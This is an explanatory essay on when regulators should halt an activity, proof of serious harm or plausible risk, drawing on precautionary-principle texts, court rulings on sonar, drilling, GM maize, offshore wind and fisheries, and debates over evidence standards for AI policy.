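# When to halt an activity: proof of serious harm or plausible risk

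## What a stopping rule consists of

A stopping rule gives someone the power or duty to halt an activity because of harm it does or might do. Such rules exist for fisheries, mines, medicines and chemicals, and more recently for the training and release of AI systems. A halt here means an order or decision to stop something under way or about to start, for a time or until certain conditions are met.

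People who accept stopping rules disagree about what should trigger them. Some want proof, or something close to it, of serious harm, meaning damage grave enough to justify a halt. (In seabed law, the phrase has a narrower meaning, a significant adverse change in the marine environment.) Others would act on a plausible risk, one supported by some evidence or a credible mechanism rather than merely conceivable. The second group tends to have asbestos in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved the causal link, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Critics answer that precaution paralyses decisions and promotes irrational fear.

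### The parts of a rule

*The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution* (Sandin, 2004) reduces many precautionary rules to a formula with four parts: a threat, uncertainty about that threat, a response to it, and a command that makes the response compulsory. The economist Alan Randall's version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses three variables: when evidence stronger than E indicates a threat more serious than T, the response should be more potent than R.

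Both formulas are good on what sets a rule off and thin on running one. A rule that an inspector could actually apply has to settle six things:

- severity: how bad the feared outcome must be;
- evidence: how strong the reasons for expecting it must be;
- burden of proof: whether the people who want to stop the activity must supply that evidence, or the people who want to continue must supply evidence of safety;
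- decision: who judges whether the evidence is good enough;
- scope: how much of the activity stops;
- ending: what allows it to start again.

The stopping threshold combines severity and evidence. Crossing it may permit a halt or require one, and which it does can depend on severity alone. In *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter on precaution in international law, Trouwborst argues that states have a right to act once there are reasonable grounds for concern about significant environmental harm. With the same evidence, that right becomes a duty when the feared harm is serious or irreversible.

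### Rio and Wingspread

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures against serious threats. One of its two common wordings is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective steps against environmental degradation.

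The other has no government backing. In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, at the invitation of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". In the group's view, people should take precautions against such threats even when scientists have not proved every link between cause and effect.

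Principle 15 requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, while the Wingspread statement sets no minimum severity, so a threat of slight harm would qualify.

The two hardly differ on evidence. Each rules out incomplete proof as an excuse for inaction, but neither sets a minimum of evidence. Later writers have tried to supply one. David Resnik, a philosopher whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, would have scientists judge plausibility by criteria such as coherence, analogy and precedent. He warns that plausible does not mean probable, since a person may find a threat plausible and still think it almost impossible that it will happen. Trouwborst sets the minimum at "reasonable grounds for concern", which requires more than speculation but does not require proof that harm is probable. The 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining uses a similar standard. Lawyers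 dispute whether the grounds have to be scientific. Trouwborst thinks they don't, and imagines a storm-damaged ship that asks to enter a port while leaking chemicals whose environmental effects nobody has studied. The state has to let the ship in or send it away, with no science to consult.

The two texts also differ in the response they call for. The Rio wording only rules out one reason for delay, so the encyclopedia classes it as the weaker of the two. Trouwborst reads it as stronger than it looks, because a ban on delaying protective measures presupposes that states must adopt them, though he concedes that it may allow delay on social or economic grounds. The Wingspread group wrote that measures should be taken, put the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, and called for an open process that includes the people affected and considers every alternative, "including no action".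 Neither text specifies when a measure should end.

The burden of proof is the part of Wingspread that alarms critics most. SEHN's announcement added to the alarm by saying that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". If that meant proof of perfect safety, nothing new would ever start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misreading. On its account, proponents would have to show safety up to some threshold, whereas previously opponents had to show harm up to some threshold. Shifting the burden doesn't settle how high the threshold should be, but it does change who has a reason to investigate. A company that must show safety will pay for studies, but it may prefer not to know about the risks if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has proposed splitting the burden, with opponents bringing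 some evidence of a serious threat and proponents supplying specified information about the activity.

### How bad and how sure

A stopping rule has to specify how severe the harm must be and how strong the evidence for it must be. "Serious harm" sets the severity and "plausible risk" sets the strength of evidence, though the two are often presented as rival standards. With two levels of each, there are four combinations.

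| | Harm shown (it has occurred, or evidence makes it likely) | Risk plausible (credible reason for concern, no proof) |
|---|---|---|
| **Any harm** | Stop on proof of any damage, however small | Stop on a credible threat of any damage: the Wingspread statement |
| **Serious harm** | Stop only on proof of grave damage: a harm trigger | Stop on a credible threat of grave damage: a risk trigger, as in Rio Principle 15 |

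The real dispute is within the bottom row. Most precautionary rules that philosophers have defended still have a severity condition. Resnik's covers threats that are "plausible and serious", Randall's covers disproportionate harm, and Stephen Gardiner's applies only where the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. Fewer rules fall in the top right cell. MacLeod's *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (2004) compares nine wordings and places the one from the World Charter for Nature, a 1982 United Nations resolution, at the strict end. Under that wording, an activity must not go ahead unless people fully understand its possible adverse effects.

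One proposal outside the table comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who has suggested ruling out any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. This rule requires a very severe harm but almost no evidence, so a merely conceivable catastrophe might be enough. Not everyone who favours a risk trigger holds this view.

An invented case shows how the four rules can lead to different decisions. A company is collecting metal-rich nodules from the deep seabed, and its machines stir up sediment. The company forecast 10 milligrams of sediment per litre of water at a monitor two kilometres away, but the monitor has read 25 for three days. Cameras on the seabed show no dead or buried animals.

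Both rules in the left-hand column let the work go on, because nobody has seen damage and the reading alone does not make damage likely. The rule in the top right cell stops it, since extra sediment could plausibly harm some animals that filter their food from the water. Under the risk trigger, the outcome depends on how serious the harm could be. If biologists have credible reason to think that a cloud this thick could smother a wide area of slow-growing animals, the machines stop. If the worst they can credibly expect is a thin dusting that clears within weeks, the machines carry on. Three days of high readings are evidence about the cloud and a reason to trust the company's other forecasts less, but they don't settle how bad the consequences would be.

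The other parts of the rule matter as much here. Camera footage that shows no damage helps the company if the regulator has the burden of proof, but it is not enough if the company has it, because cameras cover only a fraction of the seabed and slow damage would not show in three days. The decision might lie with the company's own environmental manager, who answers to people losing money by the hour, or with an outside inspector, who does not. The scope of the response can also vary, since the company could slow the machines, move them, or withdraw them all. A graduated trigger ties such responses to rising thresholds.

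The conditions for ending a halt are easy to neglect, and badly drafted ones can turn a temporary halt into a ban. If the company may restart only after showing that its sediment is harmless, but can find that out only by stirring up sediment, the halt cannot end. Randall recommends preferring responses that also produce information, such as running one machine under extra monitors, and accepting weaker evidence as grounds for using them.

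### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a halt to an activity that would not have caused the feared harm, and a miss is a failure to halt an activity that then causes it. Statisticians call the corresponding errors type I and type II. In ordinary science, researchers guard mainly against type I errors, to keep false claims out of the body of knowledge, but several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey argue that regulators should put more weight on avoiding type II errors.

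No threshold avoids both errors as long as harmless and harmful activities can look alike beforehand. Suppose an inspector boils down the evidence about each operation to one score. Harmless operations score 0 on average and harmful ones score *d*, with a bell-shaped spread of one standard deviation around each average. The inspector halts everything above a threshold *t*. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the two error rates are:

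- share of harmless operations halted = 1 − Φ(*t*)
- share of harmful operations missed = Φ(*t* − *d*)

Lowering the threshold *t* increases false alarms and reduces misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 operations are harmful and *d* is 1.35. With a threshold of 1.5, the inspector halts about 60 harmless operations and misses 56 harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.5, misses fall to 20 and false alarms rise to 278. Only better evidence can reduce both. At a threshold of 1, raising *d* from 1.35 to 2 cuts misses from 36 to 16 and leaves false alarms at 143.

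Tornado warnings provide a clearer record of this trade-off than regulation can. A warning does not affect the storm, so forecasters find out afterwards whether they were right. When a regulator halts a mine and no damage follows, the halt may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented the damage.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, applied the same bell-curve model to American warnings from 1986 to 2016. After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011 there were calls for fewer false alarms, and from 2012 forecasters seem to have demanded more evidence before warning. False alarms fell, but the share of tornadoes that never received a warning rose from 21% in 2011 to 36% in 2016. Forecasters' ability to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones stayed about the same. Some of the change came from a cut in the default length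 of a warning, from 45 minutes to 30, at the same time. Still, warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, showed little or no such shift. The extra misses were mostly weak tornadoes, so the trade looks less bad than the percentages alone suggest.

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* that the imbalance persisted. The service had met its false-alarm goal in 9 of the previous 12 years but had consistently missed its detection goal. The false-alarm goal allows up to 71% of warnings to be false. That rate is tolerable when a false alarm means an hour in the basement, but it would be a strange target for closing mines. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error causes, and a simple break-even formula can express this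 relation.

### Terms from medicine and AI

The sediment reading in the invented case is a safety signal, which is an observation, such as a test result, an incident or a cluster of reports, that suggests a danger without establishing it. The term's usage is most settled among drug regulators. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* cautions that a signal does not by itself mean that the medicine caused the reported event. Under the European drug-monitoring rules, in the chapter *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, a suspected link counts as a signal only if it is likely enough "to justify verificatory action". A signal alone therefore calls for checking, and a halt needs something more.

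For AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) makes a distinction close to the one between the table's two columns. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that is potentially harmful. The definitions also include a severity scale. The British trade association techUK reproduces the definition of a "serious AI hazard" as an event that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". This definition belongs in the same cell as Rio Principle 15.

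A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a pause. One example is the ability to carry out a major cyberattack without human help. A model can cross such a threshold in a laboratory test before it has harmed anyone. The test result shows what the model can do, but not how likely it is that the harm will follow.

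## The case for requiring proof of serious harm

People who favour requiring proof of serious harm argue that an activity should not be halted just because it could cause harm, since it may be unlikely to do so. A halt stops an activity that its operator is carrying on lawfully, often after spending heavily in reliance on a permit. The operator's losses begin on the first day and are fairly easy to count, while the harm might never have occurred. On this view, whoever orders the halt should have to show that serious harm is occurring or likely.

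Supporters also argue that requiring proof helps prevent arbitrary or overly broad orders. Almost any large activity poses a plausible risk to something, so an official who needs to show only plausible risk can stop nearly anything, and can choose targets for reasons unrelated to safety. An official who must produce evidence has to look for it, and may find that it supports only a narrower order. Most supporters require that serious harm be likely, not certain, so the objection that proof comes too late has less force against them than against someone who would wait for the damage to occur.

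Judges have worked the position out in more detail than anyone else, and their rulings support some parts of it much better than others.

### Naval sonar

The US Navy trains crews to find quiet diesel-electric submarines with mid-frequency sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. Some of this training takes place off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and others sued to make the Navy write a full environmental impact statement for 14 exercises there. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains someone while the case is going on. The Navy said that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The plaintiffs replied that beaked whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface, so people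 might not see the injured ones.

The lower courts imposed six restrictions, and the Navy fought two of them. One required it to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship. The Navy had already agreed to do so at 200 yards, and the new zone covered 121 times the area. The other required it to reduce the sonar's power when water conditions carried sound unusually far. The appeals court upheld both, reasoning that because the plaintiffs had a strong case, they needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable injury.

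In November 2008 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts called the "possibility" standard too lenient in his opinion, reproduced in Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them and that the order serves the public interest.

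The second of those conditions is a harm trigger, but it didn't decide the case. The trial judge had found a "near certainty" of irreparable harm. The appeals court, using the Navy's figures, had counted 564 physical injuries and 170,000 behavioural disturbances, although the Navy, out of caution, had classed every predicted disturbance of a beaked whale as an injury. Roberts doubted that the finding of near certainty still held with the four unchallenged restrictions in place. He ruled that even if the harm was likely, the public interest in trained crews outweighed it. Someone who proves serious harm can therefore still lose under *Winter*, which makes the ruling more demanding than a harm trigger alone.

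Roberts did not ask the Navy for the same kind of proof. The appeals court had called the burden on training "speculative", since the Navy had never worked under the new restrictions. Roberts replied that this is almost always true when someone asks a court to change a defendant's conduct, and he accepted the predictions of senior officers. The Navy did not have to wait until it could no longer train enough crews, because by then, he wrote, "it may be too late." A biologist could make the same argument about harm to whales. Defenders of the position would say the difference in treatment is deliberate, since the burden of proof belongs to whoever wants the halt.

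The opinion is also of limited use as a guide to new technologies. Roberts thought it relevant that sonar training was not a new type of activity with completely unknown effects, and that the Navy had written a 293-page assessment before the exercises. He did not say what he would require for a new activity that nobody had assessed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and, according to Justia's summary, favoured a sliding scale, on which a plaintiff who is very likely to win needs to show a lower likelihood of harm.

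### Drilling after Deepwater Horizon

In *Winter*, private groups asked a court to stop the government. More often, a government stops a company, and in those cases American judges have required something different.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven crew members and started a huge oil spill. While the oil was still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order covered 33 wells that already had permits. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, and other service companies sued.

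The law that Salazar relied on sets a low bar. It allows a suspension where there is "a threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm", so a threat is enough, and immediate harm need not be serious. Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana still blocked the moratorium on 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010). He applied the general test that decisions by American agencies must not be "arbitrary and capricious", and did not hold that Salazar had to prove another blowout likely. An agency passes that test if it has looked at the relevant facts and can show a rational connection between them and its choice.

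Feldman thought the government would probably fail that test. The safety report behind the moratorium treated deep water as anything beyond 1,000 feet, but the order applied beyond 500 feet, a figure that appears nowhere in the report. The report didn't analyze the dangers at the 33 wells, and most of the rigs had passed inspection since the explosion. Nothing suggested that Salazar had considered suspending rigs individually until they met the new safety rules. The report's summary also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium. Eight of those experts said publicly that they disagreed with it and that officials had added it after the experts' final review. The draft they had seen proposed halting only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

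The experts' complaint is good evidence for the argument about discipline. They accepted the report's safety recommendations, but the halt was the one part they had not reviewed, and the demand for reasons revealed this within a month.

Feldman's broader reasoning is weaker. He asked whether all airplanes are a danger because one was. David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental law group Earthjustice, answered in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that after a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet for six months, or for as long as it took to find the cause. Which analogy fits depends on whether the rigs shared a fault, and the government had some evidence that they did. In one study, the shear rams, blades that cut through the drill pipe to seal a runaway well, failed on three of the six rigs tested. In a follow-up, 7.5%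 of attempts on 214 pipe samples failed. Feldman could not see how this supported a finding about wells at 500 feet. That is a fair objection to where Salazar drew the line, but not to halting the deeper wells.

The victory was also short-lived, as Salazar issued a second moratorium on 12 July. Feldman's court held the department in contempt for it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). The appeals court disagreed, ruling that the new ban had not violated the injunction against the old one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012).

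### Crops that have already passed a safety review

European law comes closer to requiring proof from the regulator, at least for genetically modified crops. In 1998 the European Commission authorised Monsanto's MON 810 maize. France suspended the sale and use of the seed in December 2007 and banned planting two months later. Monsanto and other seed companies sued, and the French court asked the EU Court of Justice how strong the evidence for such a ban had to be.

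Article 34 of the EU regulation on genetically modified food and feed permits emergency measures where it is "evident" that an authorised product is "likely to constitute a serious risk". In *Monsanto and Others* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a significant risk that clearly jeopardises health or the environment. A government must establish the risk with new evidence based on reliable scientific data, not a "purely hypothetical approach", and with a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allow. It must also show that the matter is urgent. The EU court left the French court to apply the test to the French ban.

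Under this standard, a government must show a clear and serious *risk*, but need not show that the maize has harmed anyone or probably will, so even this is not quite a harm trigger. It falls between the two columns of the table in the previous section, stricter than requiring a credible concern and looser than requiring likely harm.

In April 2013 Italy asked the European Commission to ban cultivation of MON 810 maize, and sent studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency but passed the studies to the European Food Safety Authority. Italy banned the crop in July without waiting for the authority's answer. In September the authority reported no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures. Italian prosecutors meanwhile charged three growers, including Giorgio Fidenato, with planting the maize. The Italian court asked whether the precautionary principle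 could support the ban if Article 34 could not.

In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that governments may interpret Article 34 in the light of the precautionary principle but may not use the principle to relax it. General food law has a precautionary rule that allows provisional measures when an assessment has identified "the possibility of harmful effects" and scientific uncertainty remains. That rule covers all food, including products that nobody has ever reviewed, while Article 34 covers products that have been through an authorisation procedure. Corcione (2018), in *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends*, reads the judgment as confirming the strict approach of 2011.

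The two rulings are partly about who has the power to decide. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) attributes the *Fidenato* result to the balance between EU and national powers. Once the EU has authorised a crop, a member state has little room to decide for itself. Another court could therefore accept the judges' reading of Article 34 and still require less evidence from a regulator with full authority over a product.

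The case for requiring proof of serious harm is most persuasive when a competent body has already reviewed an activity and allowed it. The uncertainty is then smaller and the operator has good reason to rely on the permission, so it seems fair to require solid new evidence before withdrawing it. *Winter* fits this reasoning because the activity had a 40-year history and had undergone a long assessment. *Hornbeck* fits less well. The environmental groups on the government's side argued that the agency that had permitted the rigs was incompetent and corrupt, and Feldman conceded that, if so, compliance with its rules might mean little. This argument for a high bar largely fails when no reliable body has reviewed the activity.

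### The orders against offshore wind farms

American offshore wind is the best current test of the argument about abuse. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump, a longtime critic of the industry, suspended new leasing. On 22 August, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) ordered Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island, to stop building. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*, the project was 80% complete and had cost $5 billion. BOEM cited national security but alleged no breach of the law.

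Judge Royce Lamberth, a Reagan appointee, let work resume a month later. He called the stoppage "the height of arbitrary and capricious action" (E&E News, *Offshore wind scores rare win in Trump era*) and said the government had not shown how the project had violated its permit. The government did not appeal. At the company's figure of $2 million a day, the month had cost about $60 million.

On 22 December BOEM tried again, with a 90-day suspension of all five large wind farms under construction in federal waters. BOEM's *Director's Order* (2025), a letter to the developer of Empire Wind, off New York, refers to new classified information from the Defense Department. It warns of "serious, immediate, and irreparable harm to our great nation" and states that only a suspension could feasibly avert the harm posed by the project, but gives no further detail about that harm. The Interior Department's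 announcement named one risk, radar interference.

All five developers sued, and all five won preliminary injunctions between 12 January and 2 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Offshore Wind* (2026). The companies were now the ones asking a court to step in, so the *Winter* test required each to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm. Lamberth, who again had the Revolution Wind case, read the classified report and gave his reasons from the bench, which Roggenkamp (2026) describes in *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders For Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects*. He said that BOEM had taken a month to act on the report, which cast doubt on the claim of immediate danger. He also said that BOEM had not adequately explained how the project threatened national security or how stopping construction would help, and that officials' public remarks suggested a general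 hostility to wind power. According to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*, Lamberth said his concerns were "heightened" after Interior Secretary Doug Burgum criticised the projects in December for reasons unrelated to national security.

Judge Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, reached the same result for Empire Wind. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he thought the security concerns did not outweigh the harm to the project, on which the Norwegian company Equinor had spent $4 billion. Empire Wind needed rare construction vessels, and losing access to them could cause a delay that ended the project. The national security argument had prevailed in *Winter*, but in that case senior officers had made specific predictions about named restrictions, in declarations that both sides could read.

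The government maintains that the danger is real. "These are not made-up things," Burgum said in a February interview reported by the trade magazine Offshore (2026), where he also mentioned sonar interference and autonomous drones. He said the department would appeal. Lamberth suggested that the concerns were less serious than officials had claimed, but none of the five injunctions settles whether turbines endanger military radar. The government later asked the court to pause the Empire Wind case. A judge refused in March, finding that going ahead would do the government minimal harm, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Empire Leaseholder LLC v. Burgum* (2026), and in May the developers asked for a final judgment.

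People who worry about political halts can fairly point to this episode, but it less clearly supports requiring proof of serious harm. BOEM's letter already used the language of serious and irreparable harm, which was easy to do. The orders failed because a judge could read the secret evidence and ask what it had to do with the halt. Feldman had asked Salazar much the same question under a statute that requires only a threat. With the same review, a rule that let officials act on a credible risk would probably have blocked the wind orders too, because Lamberth's complaint was that officials had not credibly explained the risk. Requiring proof of likely harm would protect further against abuse, but it would also block some honest orders.

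A developer that wins in court can still face further government action against its project. Revolution Wind began delivering power in March 2026 and installed its last turbine in September. In October the Justice Department asked a court to send the project's 2023 approval back to the Interior Department for reconsideration, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Let It Re-Evaluate Revolution Wind's COP* (2026). Within days it had made similar requests about three other projects, The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Targets Fourth Offshore Wind Project for Remand* reports. If an existing approval justifies a high bar for halting a project, a government that cannot meet that bar has an obvious reason to challenge the approval. The government has also spent $4 billion on buyout settlements, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Renews Battle to Upend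 US Offshore Wind-Farm Developments* (2026), and the uncertainty has led major international developers to freeze or leave American projects despite the industry's record in court.

### "Evidence-based" AI policy

In AI, the same position is usually called evidence-based policy. Its fullest statement is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They observe that researchers disagree sharply about how serious the risks of AI are, and argue that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of those risks and of what reduces them. They want policymakers to look at marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as a search engine. They also propose agreeing in advance which policy responses should follow from which conditions. Those conditions can include a model's capabilities as well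 as demonstrated harms, so the proposal is more flexible than a rule that allows action only after harm has been shown.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the stricter argument in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count forecasts of human extinction from AI among such beliefs, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate a probability and no accepted theory from which to derive one. Such forecasts are therefore only the forecaster's judgement expressed as a number. This is the argument from lawful activity again, but it emphasises whether a government can justify the halt to the people who bear the burden. It is strong against a halt that rests only on such forecasts, and weaker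 against one that follows a test in which a particular model did something dangerous.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticize the general demand for proof in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable, but worry that a high standard of evidence leads regulators to systematically neglect some risks, because harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure leave less evidence than familiar ones. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

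The history is a reason to ask who is demanding proof, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. Bommasani and his colleagues are mostly academics, and they want companies to disclose more. A stronger objection to requiring proof concerns who holds the information. Inspectors could board the drilling rigs, and the European Food Safety Authority could read Italy's studies, but a government that has to prove serious harm from an AI model may depend on the developer for the proof, and the developer has the least reason to look for it. The argument from *Fidenato* doesn't help developers much either, since neither the United States nor the EU requires general-purpose models to pass an official safety review before release.

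Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Someone who favors requiring proof of serious harm could accept nearly all of these, because a duty to hand over test results does not halt any activity. The remaining disagreement is about what a government may do while the evidence is still coming in.

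## The case for stopping on a plausible risk

The argument for halting an activity on a plausible risk starts from the fact that some damage cannot be undone. If a regulator waits for proof that dredging will wipe out a seabed community, the community may already be dead when the proof arrives. Supporters therefore think credible indications of grave or irreversible harm should be enough to justify a halt while the investigation continues. They accept that some halts will turn out to have been unnecessary, but they consider this better than permitting an activity that drives a species extinct, since an operator can usually recover from a mistaken halt.

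### The seabed opinion of 2011

The best-known legal version of this idea came from a question about liability for seabed mining. Companies that want to mine the international seabed need a state to sponsor them. Nauru, a Pacific island state with fewer than 10,000 people, had agreed to sponsor one and wanted to know what it might owe if the mining caused damage. In 2010 the International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, put a more general version of the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

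*Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, held that the International Seabed Authority's exploration rules require sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which is itself non-binding. It also held that, apart from those rules, every sponsoring state has a due diligence duty to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage by its contractors. That duty applies even where scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregarded those risks would be in breach.

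The judges forbade states to ignore a plausible risk, but they did not order anyone to stop mining because of one. Due diligence requires a state to make a proper effort, and a state that has done so is not in breach merely because damage occurs. The state must make and enforce rules, monitor the contractor and see that it assesses its environmental impact. Riskier work requires more effort, so mining requires more than exploration does. A halt might be the only appropriate measure in some cases, but anyone who uses the opinion to support a moratorium on deep-sea mining has to argue separately that this is such a case.

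The opinion is also vague about severity. The judges noted that Principle 15 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, but their sentence about plausible indications refers only to "damage". Read literally, that sentence covers even slight harm, as the Wingspread statement does. The vagueness matters less than it would in a rule for halting an activity, because the appropriate response to a slight risk may be another month of monitoring.

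In *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, the international lawyer David Freestone (2011) called the ruling historic and noted that it was the tribunal's first completely unanimous one. He thought the most significant part might be the Chamber's remark about a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. A trend is not yet a rule, and liability puts more immediate pressure on a sponsoring state, which must pay for damage that results from its own lack of diligence. This gives the state a reason to take early warnings seriously, but nobody can collect compensation until the damage has happened.

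### Tuna and driftnets

In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) restricted a fishing programme on disputed evidence. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had agreed national quotas for southern bluefin tuna. That June, Japan began an experimental fishing programme on top of its quota, with further rounds planned for 2000 and 2001. It argued that the extra catch posed no further threat to the stock and would help scientists judge whether the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand replied that the catch could endanger the stock's existence. They started arbitration and asked ITLOS to stop the programme in the meantime.

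In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), an order issued in August, the judges wrote that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. They still called for "prudence and caution" and told all three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas (6,065 tonnes for Japan). Experimental fishing could continue only if the other parties consented or the catch counted against the quota. The judges voted 18 to 4 for the quotas and 20 to 2 for the limits on experimental fishing, according to the tribunal's press release, *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures* (1999).

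Japan had raised a real difficulty for supporters of precaution, because the fishing they wanted to stop was supposed to reduce the uncertainty about the stock. The judges sensibly allowed Japan to keep collecting data, provided that it reduced its commercial catch to make up for the fish it took for research.

The order supports the position less than it first seems to. All three governments agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history, so serious harm had already occurred. They disagreed about how much worse the extra fishing would make the depletion. Intervention is easier to justify in that situation than when nobody has yet seen any damage.

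One of the judges, Tullio Treves, gave a more general reason in a separate opinion, published by ITLOS (1999). A court that issues a temporary order wants to keep the facts from changing before the case is decided. Treves therefore thought precaution was "inherent in the very notion of provisional measures", whether or not customary law required it. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view nine years later in *Winter*, when it required whale campaigners to show that harm was likely. Treves's reasoning seems to cover whales as well as tuna, but it is more persuasive for tuna, because the fish that Japan left in the sea would mostly still be there to catch later, whereas Chief Justice Roberts worried that the Navy could not make up lost training in time.

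Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case* reports that in August 2000 the arbitrators decided they had no jurisdiction. Nobody ruled on whose science was right, and the restrictions ended after less than a year.

The UN General Assembly went further in its resolutions on large driftnets, curtains of fine mesh that fishing crews left drifting on the high seas to catch squid and tuna. Some were tens of kilometres long, and the nets also caught dolphins, turtles and seabirds. In resolution 44/225, of December 1989, the Assembly recommended a moratorium on such fishing from the end of June 1992, except in regions where the countries concerned adopted effective conservation measures based on statistically sound analysis.

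Resolution 46/215, of December 1991, contained no such exemption. The UN General Assembly asked states to halve their driftnet fishing by mid-1992 and to stop it on the high seas by the end of that year. It noted that countries had reviewed the best available data and had not been able to conclude that the nets posed no threat to marine life. The Assembly treated that finding as a reason to stop, although a rule requiring proof of serious harm would have let the fishing continue.

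General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the main driftnet fleets, from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, largely withdrew. The fisheries scholars William Burke, Mark Freeberg and Edward Miles attacked the resolutions in a 1994 article as a bad precedent for managing other fisheries. They had a point, since few fisheries could show that they do no harm. But observers had seen driftnets bring up dead animals, and only the effect of those deaths on whole populations remained uncertain.

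### Proof of safety

A stronger version of the position puts the burden of proof on the operator. European conservation law has come close to this since a dispute over cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a shallow tidal area on the Dutch coast and a protected site for birds. Mechanical dredgers scraped up the top few centimetres of the seabed and took shellfish that the birds eat. Two Dutch conservation groups challenged the dredgers' licences, and a Dutch court asked the EU Court of Justice how to apply the Habitats Directive, the main EU law on protected sites.

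Under the European Court of Justice's *Waddenzee* judgment of September 2004, authorities must have a project assessed unless objective information rules out a significant effect on the protected site. They may then approve it only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that it will leave the site's integrity unharmed, so they must refuse permission if the evidence is unclear.

In the *Waddenzee* case, cockle fishermen had worked in the Wadden Sea for years, but this did not help them because they needed a new licence every year and the judges treated each one as a new project. In the *Fidenato* case on genetically modified maize, by contrast, past approval protected the growers. Much of the difference comes from the legislation. The Habitats Directive requires authorities to make sure an activity is safe before they approve it, while Article 34 of the EU regulation on genetically modified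 food and feed requires them to identify a serious risk before they withdraw approval.

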